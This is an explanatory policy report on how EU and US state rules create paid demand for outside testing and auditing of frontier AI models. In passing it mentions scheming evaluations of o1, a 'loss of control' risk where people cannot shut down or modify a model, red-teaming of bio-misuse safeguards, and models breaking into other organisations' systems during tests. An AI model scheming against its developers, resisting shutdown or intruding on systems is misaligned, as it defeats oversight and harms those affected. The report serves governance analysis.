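# Legal mandates as a source of paid demand for frontier AI model testing

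## Who tests frontier models from outside, and who has paid for it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold against people who try to get around them. They publish the results with the model in a document called a system card. Developers do most of this testing themselves. They hand some of it to outsiders, and for years they did so purely by choice.

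Since 2025, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and several US state laws have given developers legal reasons to hire outside evaluators or auditors. How much new income the rules create for these outsiders depends on what work they were already doing for developers and who was paying for it.

### Four services

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" almost interchangeably for very different services. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) distinguishes between tests of what a system can do, tests for problematic behaviour, and assessments of a company's safety protocols. Tests of safeguards should count as a fourth service. All of these examine a model except the assessment of safety protocols, a compliance audit that examines the company.

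A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gives the example of METR, a Californian nonprofit that tested its o1 model on tasks in autonomous work and AI research. The developer gets a score, or a judgment on whether the model has come near a dangerous level of ability. Drawing out a model's full abilities, known as elicitation, is the hard part. A weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is, so evaluators want access to more than the public product. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints (saved versions) of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Some evaluators also get variants without the usual refusals. Even so, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability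 Evaluations* (2026) describes limited access, technical information and time as normal for this work, and argues that wider access would leave fewer dangerous abilities undetected.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to do harm. The nonprofit Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming, meaning covert action against the intentions of its developers. Such a test gives evidence of whether a behaviour appears in the situations the evaluator has built, but generalising from those to ordinary use is unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make such results informative outside the specific test settings. Prompts and answers alone provide limited evidence of a model's tendencies. Under an agreement that OpenAI announced in autumn 2026, Apollo gets training data,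 flagged behaviours and records of interventions along with the models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In safeguard testing, testers try to break the protections around a model and list the weaknesses they find, ideally with evidence that the fixes work. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, describes roughly weekly meetings and repeated rounds in which AISI probed the defences, OpenAI strengthened them and AISI probed again. OpenAI supplied non-public testing resources and special configurations, which helped the testers find failures that would have been harder for an outside attacker to reproduce.

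A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own published framework requires. The clearest example is in Illinois, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers (roughly, companies that build frontier models and have over $500 million in yearly revenue) to hire an independent auditor every year. Suppose such a company's frontier AI framework (its published protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks) includes a commitment to run a biological-weapons test before each major release. The auditor would ask for the record of the test, the name of the person who signed it off and an account of what followed any bad result. This work relies on documents, logs and interviews, and the auditor might never prompt the model. The auditor gives an opinion on the company's conduct, so a company that followed its procedures could pass even if its model was dangerous.

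Others draw this line differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 other researchers, uses "auditing" for a rigorous outside assessment of a company's safety and security practices, and acknowledges that such auditing does not yet exist. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, argues that this literature conflates two jobs, weighing a company's evidence and producing new facts about a model. According to the post, these jobs are several steps apart and probably require very different skills. It gives the example of a security tester who tries to break into a company's systems, and finds no particular benefit in having that person work for the organisation that gives the overall verdict. The objection seems right. If the skills differ, a rule that requires an audit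 may send money to people who don't test models at all.

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, sorts them by three functions they serve for developers. In confirmation, the outsider reruns the developer's tests or reviews the methods and reasoning behind them. In robustness assessments, which the Forum calls open-ended, the outsider picks its own methods. In supplementation, the outsider lends expertise or extra staff to the developer's own team, so a developer that pays for it is buying labour more than scrutiny. The report expressly excludes regulatory compliance assessments, so it gives a fair picture of what developers want from outsiders when regulation is not a factor.

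### The suppliers

The best-known outside testers of frontier models are nonprofits. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Commercial testers charge for their work. Pattern Labs, a security company, has tested models for OpenAI. Scale AI, which mainly sells training data, was the first outside evaluator that the US AI Safety Institute authorised to assess models on its behalf (FedScoop, *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, early 2025).

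Public institutes are government bodies that test models by agreement with developers. The main ones are Britain's AISI and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute.

Audit firms, the accounting and consulting companies paid to check other companies' conduct, have come late to frontier AI. The closest example is the consulting company Accenture, which agreed in September 2026 to supply Anthropic with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists mostly model-testing tasks, but adds that embedded evaluators can also verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

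### Invitations, credits, gifts and some contracts

Companies invited outside testers to examine their models before any law required outside testing. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. It warned that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version and further training of the model by the testers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats that warning and calls METR's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others a set of informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits, but there was no formal arrangement and no commitment that the access would continue.

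Public institutes made outside testing more formal, though it remained voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US institute access to new models before and after release. That November, the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Developers could skip outside testing altogether without breaking the promises in their own frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wording. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Brundage, quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* in January 2026, said that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts and that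 they "kind of write their own rules". *Embedded Assessments* also reports that most outside evaluators have had limited access, testing checkpoints through an API (a programming interface that takes in prompts and returns answers) with no view of the developer's internal systems.

Much of what developers gave in return was payment in kind. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units in which developers meter model use) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that Brundage's new institute, AVERI, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but takes API credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need that developer's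 goodwill to do its work. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, who leads METR, listed free model access among the reasons METR is not immune to conflicting incentives.

Philanthropy paid for most of the salaries at such places. METR's donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the British government's AISI has also contributed. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to cover 14 staff. Some of its donors worked at leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, invited proposals for research on capability evaluations, saying that these were not on track to fill the role that governance schemes had assigned to them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too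 small for a robust system, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

Paid contracts existed before the mandates. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* reported that in 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to design new evaluations. It would back a pilot of a few weeks and, if it liked the result, either scale up the effort or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Anthropic would then be buying a test it could run itself, rather than an outsider's assessment. OpenAI does pay outsiders for assessments, with funding or subsidised computing, and never ties payment to the result, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing. Nonprofits also sell services. Epoch AI's *Support us* says the research group tries to charge partners at least what industry consultants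 would, so that it doesn't end up subsidising them. METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

The developer set the terms of outside testing, whoever paid for it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes engagements that a company merely opts into from those that it commissions and pays for. It argues that opt-in engagements create no incentive for independent evaluation and may limit what the evaluator can report, while commissioned ones can create a conflict of interest.

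### A map of the funders

The best attempt to count outside tests and trace their funding is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, developers ran 68% internally, which leaves about 166 run by others, or a little over two per system card. The same few outside evaluators recur from one developer to the next, and in some cases a developer funds the evaluator that helps to assess its models. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce.

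Funding would be similarly concentrated in any young field that only a few donors care about, so the concentration is not in itself sinister. But if two or three foundations stopped funding this work, a good part of the outside testing that developers report could disappear.

The map misses a lot, as the researchers acknowledge, because it includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. System cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them at all. Nobody can trace an unnamed evaluator to a funder. System cards may also omit tests that outsiders run on their own initiative and publish elsewhere. A separate survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, searched for outside work directly and examined 248 third-party sources and 186 release reports from developers. It covered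 topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, so its counts aren't comparable with the map's, but it shows how much a reader of system cards alone could miss.

Fees are even harder to trace. A nonprofit often lists its donors, but a commercial tester has little reason to publish its clients or prices. The 68% is a share of reported evaluations rather than of spending, since a quick benchmark run and a month of expert probing each count as one evaluation. A legal mandate would be expected to increase fees for service in particular, but baseline data on them are the scarcest.

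### Four degrees of legal pressure

The rules that now bear on outside testing differ in how hard they push. In descending order of force:

- A duty to buy. The developer must hire an outsider whether or not it sees the need. The annual audit in Illinois is of this kind.
- A duty with exemptions. The developer must bring in an outsider unless one of the listed exceptions applies. The EU Code of Practice takes this approach to model evaluations, for the companies that have signed it.
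- A duty to disclose whether outsiders were used. The developer must publish its practice, and nothing in such a rule by itself makes it hire anyone. Illinois has this too: a large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties.
- A voluntary credential. The state certifies evaluators and leaves developers free to ignore them. Under a California law of September 2026 an organisation can earn designation as an independent verification organization (IVO), an AI auditor with proven expertise, but Kalkar and colleagues note that no developer has to obtain an IVO's evaluation.

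This scale does not cover political promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but no law enforces it. Such promises make it harder to tell why a developer pays for testing, since one that hires an evaluator in late 2026 may be responding to a statute, a president or concerns among its own staff.

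The rules also differ in which service they name, as well as in how strongly they require it. In these examples, the unconditional duty to buy applies to a compliance audit, which may involve no model testing. The strongest rule for model evaluations is the European one, which has exemptions.

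## What must a developer obtain from outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice?

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agrees to have qualified outsiders test each new systemic-risk model before release, in addition to its own tests. It may skip outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if the developer looked for an evaluator and found none. Systemic-risk models are the general-purpose AI models that the EU AI Act places under its strictest duties. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in the US state laws is ten times higher.

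### How a voluntary code came to matter

The binding rule is Article 55 of the AI Act. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, attack it in adversarial tests, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These duties don't specify who does the testing, so a developer could read them as allowing its own staff to do it.

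The role for independent external evaluators comes from the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, makes that role part of one way for a developer to meet Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission says in its questions and answers that it imposes no obligations beyond those in the Act.

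Signing still has a practical advantage. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page about the Code, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. For signatories, the Commission's AI Office focuses on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that ignores the clause on outside evaluators therefore loses that advantage and has to defend itself directly under Article 55. Even a signatory that follows the whole Code is not fully protected, since the drafters note that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

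The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Many of the 21 signatures probably create no demand for outside testing, because the safety chapter matters only to the few developers with systemic-risk models. Companies that did not sign have the same duties under Article 55 and must show in their own way that they meet them. One of them could argue that internal tests are enough, and the Commission has not yet had to rule publicly on that argument.

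The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office promised to treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith. This grace period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

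### The duty, risk by risk

The clause on outside evaluators is Appendix 3.5, and it applies separately to each risk. Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- CBRN: the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause such an accident.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
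- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

If a signatory identifies further systemic risks in its own model, the clause covers those as well.

Outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment, which a signatory must finish before it puts the model on the market. The signatory must redo the assessment whenever it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it also sends the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model qualifies for the safer-model exemption described below. It may reuse any part of the earlier work that is still sound. Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests, often automated, which it can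 do without outside evaluators.

One evaluator per risk appears to be enough. The Code refers to evaluators in the plural, but its reporting rules have the signatory explain its choice "if at least one independent external evaluator" took part. A single organisation can cover several risks if it has expertise in each.

To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and proper information security. It must agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them. It must also be independent of the developer in its finances, operations and management, although being paid by the developer complicates this. The Code has no licensing scheme or register of approved evaluators, so the signatory chooses one and then justifies its choice to the AI Office.

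### What the evaluator gets

Appendix 3.4 lists what model evaluation teams need, and Appendix 3.5 applies the same list to outside evaluators. The list goes well beyond the limited access that most outside testers have had.

Evaluators get access to the model and, "as appropriate", to its activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt), its gradients (which show how changes to the model would alter its output) and the raw scores used to pick each word. They also get its chains of thought (the written reasoning that many models produce before answering) and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

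The developer also hands over information such as the model's specification, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests. It provides a computing budget large enough for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is.

The drafters also give "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. That is four working weeks to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. An example has less force than a fixed minimum, but a developer that allows only one week should expect to have to justify it.

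A signatory must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise, the developer could train its next model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the evaluator would need a new test.

These entitlements are imprecise because the words "appropriate" and "adequate" recur throughout, and the signatory initially decides what they mean. The signatory may also weigh the security risk of deep access. Outsiders may have to pass a background check, as employees would, before they can read an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model).

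### Two ways out

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models will probably excuse the most releases. To use it, a signatory must establish that it has a safe reference model to compare the new model with.

A model can serve as a reference model if it has been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office and a finding that its risks are acceptable, or if it was on the market before 10 July 2025. In both cases the signatory needs detailed knowledge of the model and must have no other reasonable grounds for doubting its safety. Models from before the Code can therefore qualify even if no outsider tested them. By late 2026 this is a small concession, since it helps only with models no more dangerous than those of mid-2025.

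The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model for the risk in question. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause that kind of harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. It must also have no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The signatory must leave a margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, including the outside tests.

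On the better reading of the Code, a developer must compare each new model with the last one that went through the full assessment, not with one that was itself exempted. Otherwise, a developer could upgrade a model in many small steps and call each step similar to the one before. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but it describes exempted models as having parts of the full assessment still undone, which suggests that they cannot serve as the reference for later models.

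The other exemption applies if a signatory could not appoint a qualified evaluator even though it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then count the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

A 20-day call followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight working weeks, not counting contract negotiations, so a developer that starts thinking about evaluators a month before launch is too late. The Code's weak point is that it does not require signatories to offer a reasonable fee, or any fee. A company could in principle invite evaluators on terms that none would accept and then report that it found nobody. This is harder to do because signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose and must justify the lack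 of an evaluator in the Model Report, the safety file that the AI Office receives for each model.

### Three releases in one year

Suppose a signatory releases a flagship in January that is more capable than anything it has sold before. In March it adds a small, cheap model trained to imitate the flagship and fitted with the same safeguards. In July it releases an upgraded flagship that is much better at writing software and working unsupervised for hours, but does no better than the January version on tests of biology and persuasion. The table shows where the signatory needs an outside evaluator.

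| Risk | January: flagship | March: small derivative | July: upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | No | Depends on the benchmarks |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Depends on the benchmarks |

The flagship needs outside tests for all four risks because no earlier model is comparable to it. If the company searched properly for someone to test manipulation and found nobody, it would no longer need an outside test for that risk, but it would have to note the added uncertainty.

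By March the flagship has been through the full process, so the company can use it as the reference. The small model scores lower on everything and has the same safeguards, so the company runs its lightweight benchmarks, writes up the comparison and does not need an outside evaluator. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the same example with Anthropic's models: once a developer has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has little left to do for the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. The result would change if the company published the small model's parameters for download, because users could then remove the safeguards and the company could hardly claim that the two models were alike in every relevant way.

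The July upgrade clearly needs outside tests for cyber offence and loss of control. Whether it needs them for the other two risks depends on which benchmarks are "relevant", which the official text does not settle. If only tests of biology and persuasion count, the upgrade scores no higher than its predecessor and is exempt for those two risks. If tests of general ability count too, it scores higher and needs outside evaluators for all four. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the drafting group's vice-chairs, has a version of the sentence on relevant benchmarks that calls for tests of both general and risk-specific abilities. Zacherl tells readers to treat any discrepancy with the official text as his own error, so a developer could not be held to his wording. But it does suggest that at least one drafter had the stricter test in mind.

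Over the year, the company needs outside testing in six to eight of twelve possible cases. A developer that releases many small models and few flagships would need far less.

### What changed in the drafting

According to the Commission, the process that produced the Code involved more than 1,400 participants, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. After a first round of comments, the experts refined and expanded their text in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March and was meant to stay usable for models not yet built. The final version arrived ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

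Lobbyists during this period pushed for looser forms of outside scrutiny. They asked that the Code rely less on giving evaluators extensive access and recognise a range of methods used after release, such as external research, bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) and responsible disclosure of flaws. The final chapter includes these methods as ways of monitoring a model once it is on the market, but they do not replace the outside evaluation before release. Lobbyists also asked that the Code cover only the model itself and not the products built around it. The drafters compromised by applying the chapter only to developers of models but requiring them to consider the surrounding software when they assess the risks.

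Developers gained more from the safer-model exemption, which the FAR.AI talk describes as an addition that keeps attention on the frontier. In a statement on the final chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Under the resulting compromise, developers have a firm duty to obtain outside testing for the strongest model in a family and little or no such duty for the rest.

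### Does this create a paying customer?

Not by itself. The Code obliges a signatory to obtain an outside evaluation, and it can do so without buying one.

The nearest thing to a payment clause is the list of resources in Appendix 3.4, which includes computing budgets, engineering support and "adequate staffing". The same passage allows the developer to rely on the evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate. This makes more sense if evaluators bring and pay their own staff, although a generous reading would require the developer to fund them. The reporting rules use the word "procure", but only to mean that the developer gets the evaluator to send information straight to the AI Office. Computing time and engineers' hours cost the developer money, but they are not income from which an evaluator can pay salaries.

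A developer could therefore probably satisfy the clause without paying, by using a public institute. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have the expertise, and neither depends on a developer for its budget, so they should pass the independence test more easily than a contractor would. The Code does not reserve the work for European organisations. A developer that already sends its models to both institutes can comply most cheaply by continuing to do so and including their findings in the Model Report.

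The institutes choose what they test, though, and are not obliged to give any developer four weeks of work on a launch schedule. They also may not cover every risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025) compared developers' practice with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. It records that the two institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, which is relevant to loss of control. It records no test of manipulation by either institute. If the Code has led developers to buy any new outside testing, it is most likely for harmful manipulation, because they already had outside help with the other risks.

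Official guidance has so far dealt more with the quality of outside evaluations than with their cost. When the Commission wrote to developers in August 2026, it enclosed instructions on how outside evaluation should be done, according to its vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Arab 48 adds that the Commission has advised companies on how much time evaluations need. Neither report mentions fees. The AI Office has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asked experts for input on embedded evaluations. Such guidance could affect spending indirectly. If the AI Office came to expect evaluators to spend a month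 or more inside the company, fewer could afford to work free of charge.

Smaller companies may also ask the AI Office for support or resources to meet the clause, in which case European taxpayers could bear some of the cost.

After release, signatories have a further duty to outside evaluators, which brings in even less revenue. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version of the model on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. Free access is valuable to a researcher with a grant, but it doesn't provide a paying customer for a company that depends on fees. The safer-model exemption applies here too.

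The chapter contains little about compliance audits. A signatory should obtain outside assurance about its risk management "as appropriate", and independent security reviews if its own expertise is inadequate. Neither provision is equivalent to the yearly audit that Illinois will require.

### What signatories have done so far

The Future of Life Institute's comparison is the most detailed public record of what developers do in practice. It draws on system cards, technical reports and companies' survey answers. The table covers the four developers in the comparison that have signed the safety chapter.

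| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest continuous access | Deepest access reported | Evaluators' test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Not stated | Pre-release versions | Not stored |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio, AISI and CAISI | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Not stored, on request and where feasible |
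| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Model with safety filters off | Not logged or kept, though some evaluators agree to share it |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Not logged or kept |

OpenAI gave outside evaluators less than the 20 business days in Appendix 3.4, and xAI gave them more. Google DeepMind's range runs from below 20 days to above it. Anthropic gave AISI access to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before releasing the model. None of the four developers reports letting outsiders examine activations or gradients. Under Appendix 3.5, the developer needs the evaluator's permission to keep test data, but at OpenAI the evaluator had to ask for the data not to be kept.

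Coverage of the four risks is uneven. OpenAI's outside testers covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and several aspects of loss of control. The closest entry on manipulation is a review of "psychosocial harms" by Microsoft's red team, whose independence is doubtful because Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. Both outside tests listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 concern misalignment. Anthropic may have relied on an exemption for the other risks, or the comparison may omit outside tests that covered them.

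The table mostly shows developers' usual practice, so it is useful as a baseline but should not be read as a list of breaches. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the Code did, and OpenAI and Anthropic released their models during the one-year grace period. The comparison contains only one direct statement about payment, which is that Google DeepMind compensates its outside evaluators for their time. It was paying for at least some of this work before any European rule required it.

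There is less evidence for 2026, partly because of how the Code is designed. Signatories give the AI Office the full Model Report, including any available reports by outside evaluators and any justification for not using them. They publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore can't count how often signatories have claimed either exemption. Developers' framework documents don't fill this gap, because their hedged promises of outside evaluation are weaker than Appendix 3.5. METR (2025) derived a template framework from the Code and released it for anyone to copy, with sections on qualified evaluation teams and independent external assessors. It shows how a developer might write the duty into its own rules, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

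### The first enforcement step

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts them on 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so the later date may be that of the announcement.

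One set of requests dealt with copyright and training data. The other dealt with safety and security, and Mondaq lists independent external model evaluations among the topics it covered. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the companies contacted. The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, which gave the Commission another reason to ask about safety.

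For evaluators, the subject of the letters matters more than their number. A developer that used no outside evaluator now has to explain why to an authority that can impose fines, and hiring one may be easier than defending an exemption. But a request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found wrongdoing. Arab 48 reported that, as of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies.

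The Commission's public tone has been harsher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or "even recall" AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the written answers prove insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models. It will need skilled evaluators to use them, and it already pays METR for technical assistance. Some of the money that the European rules bring to model testing may therefore come from the regulator instead of the companies it regulates.

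## Which US state laws make a developer hire an outside auditor?

Only Illinois requires developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, but does not have to test a model. California and New York require developers to publish some information about their use of outsiders, but neither state requires developers to use any. California is also setting up a system to certify and register AI auditors, but frontier developers don't have to hire one.

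### The Illinois audit

Section 10(d) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition of a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

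The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. The duties to have a framework and to have it audited begin on the same day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have little to examine. A developer could reasonably wait until late 2028, so the first public reports might not appear until 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name the standards. In financial auditing the phrase refers to an established set of rules, and frontier AI safety has no equivalent. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, provided it has worked with such people before. Illinois does not license these auditors. The Act also restricts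 financial ties between auditor and developer, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking and copying.

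The auditor's report has seven required parts:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff to be responsible for compliance and given them the power to do the job;
- the people who worked on the audit;
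- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
- the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full version for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

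The redacted copy also goes to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. The National Law Review's client alert *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* states that the two offices receive full reports, but Section 10(d) entitles them only to a redacted one, even on request. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports the offices hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected the offices to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

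A large frontier developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's ceiling is 3%. The leading developers earn many times more than the threshold. A fine this small would not deter a company that badly wanted to keep auditors from seeing its records. But refusing the audit would also mean a public lawsuit over safety, and most of these companies would probably pay far more than an audit fee to avoid one.

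### What the auditor examines

The words "this Section" limit the audit to Section 10. Under that section, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. It must publish a transparency report with each new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

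The auditor does not check compliance with the Act's separate rules on reporting safety incidents to the state or protecting whistleblowers. The audit does cover incidents indirectly, because the framework has to address how the developer identifies and responds to them.

Section 10 also requires the developer to "comply with" its framework. This makes the company's own promises legal requirements, and the auditor has to check whether the company kept them, for example, whether it ran a test it had promised. The auditor could criticise a poor test as a matter of internal controls, but the required opinion concerns compliance.

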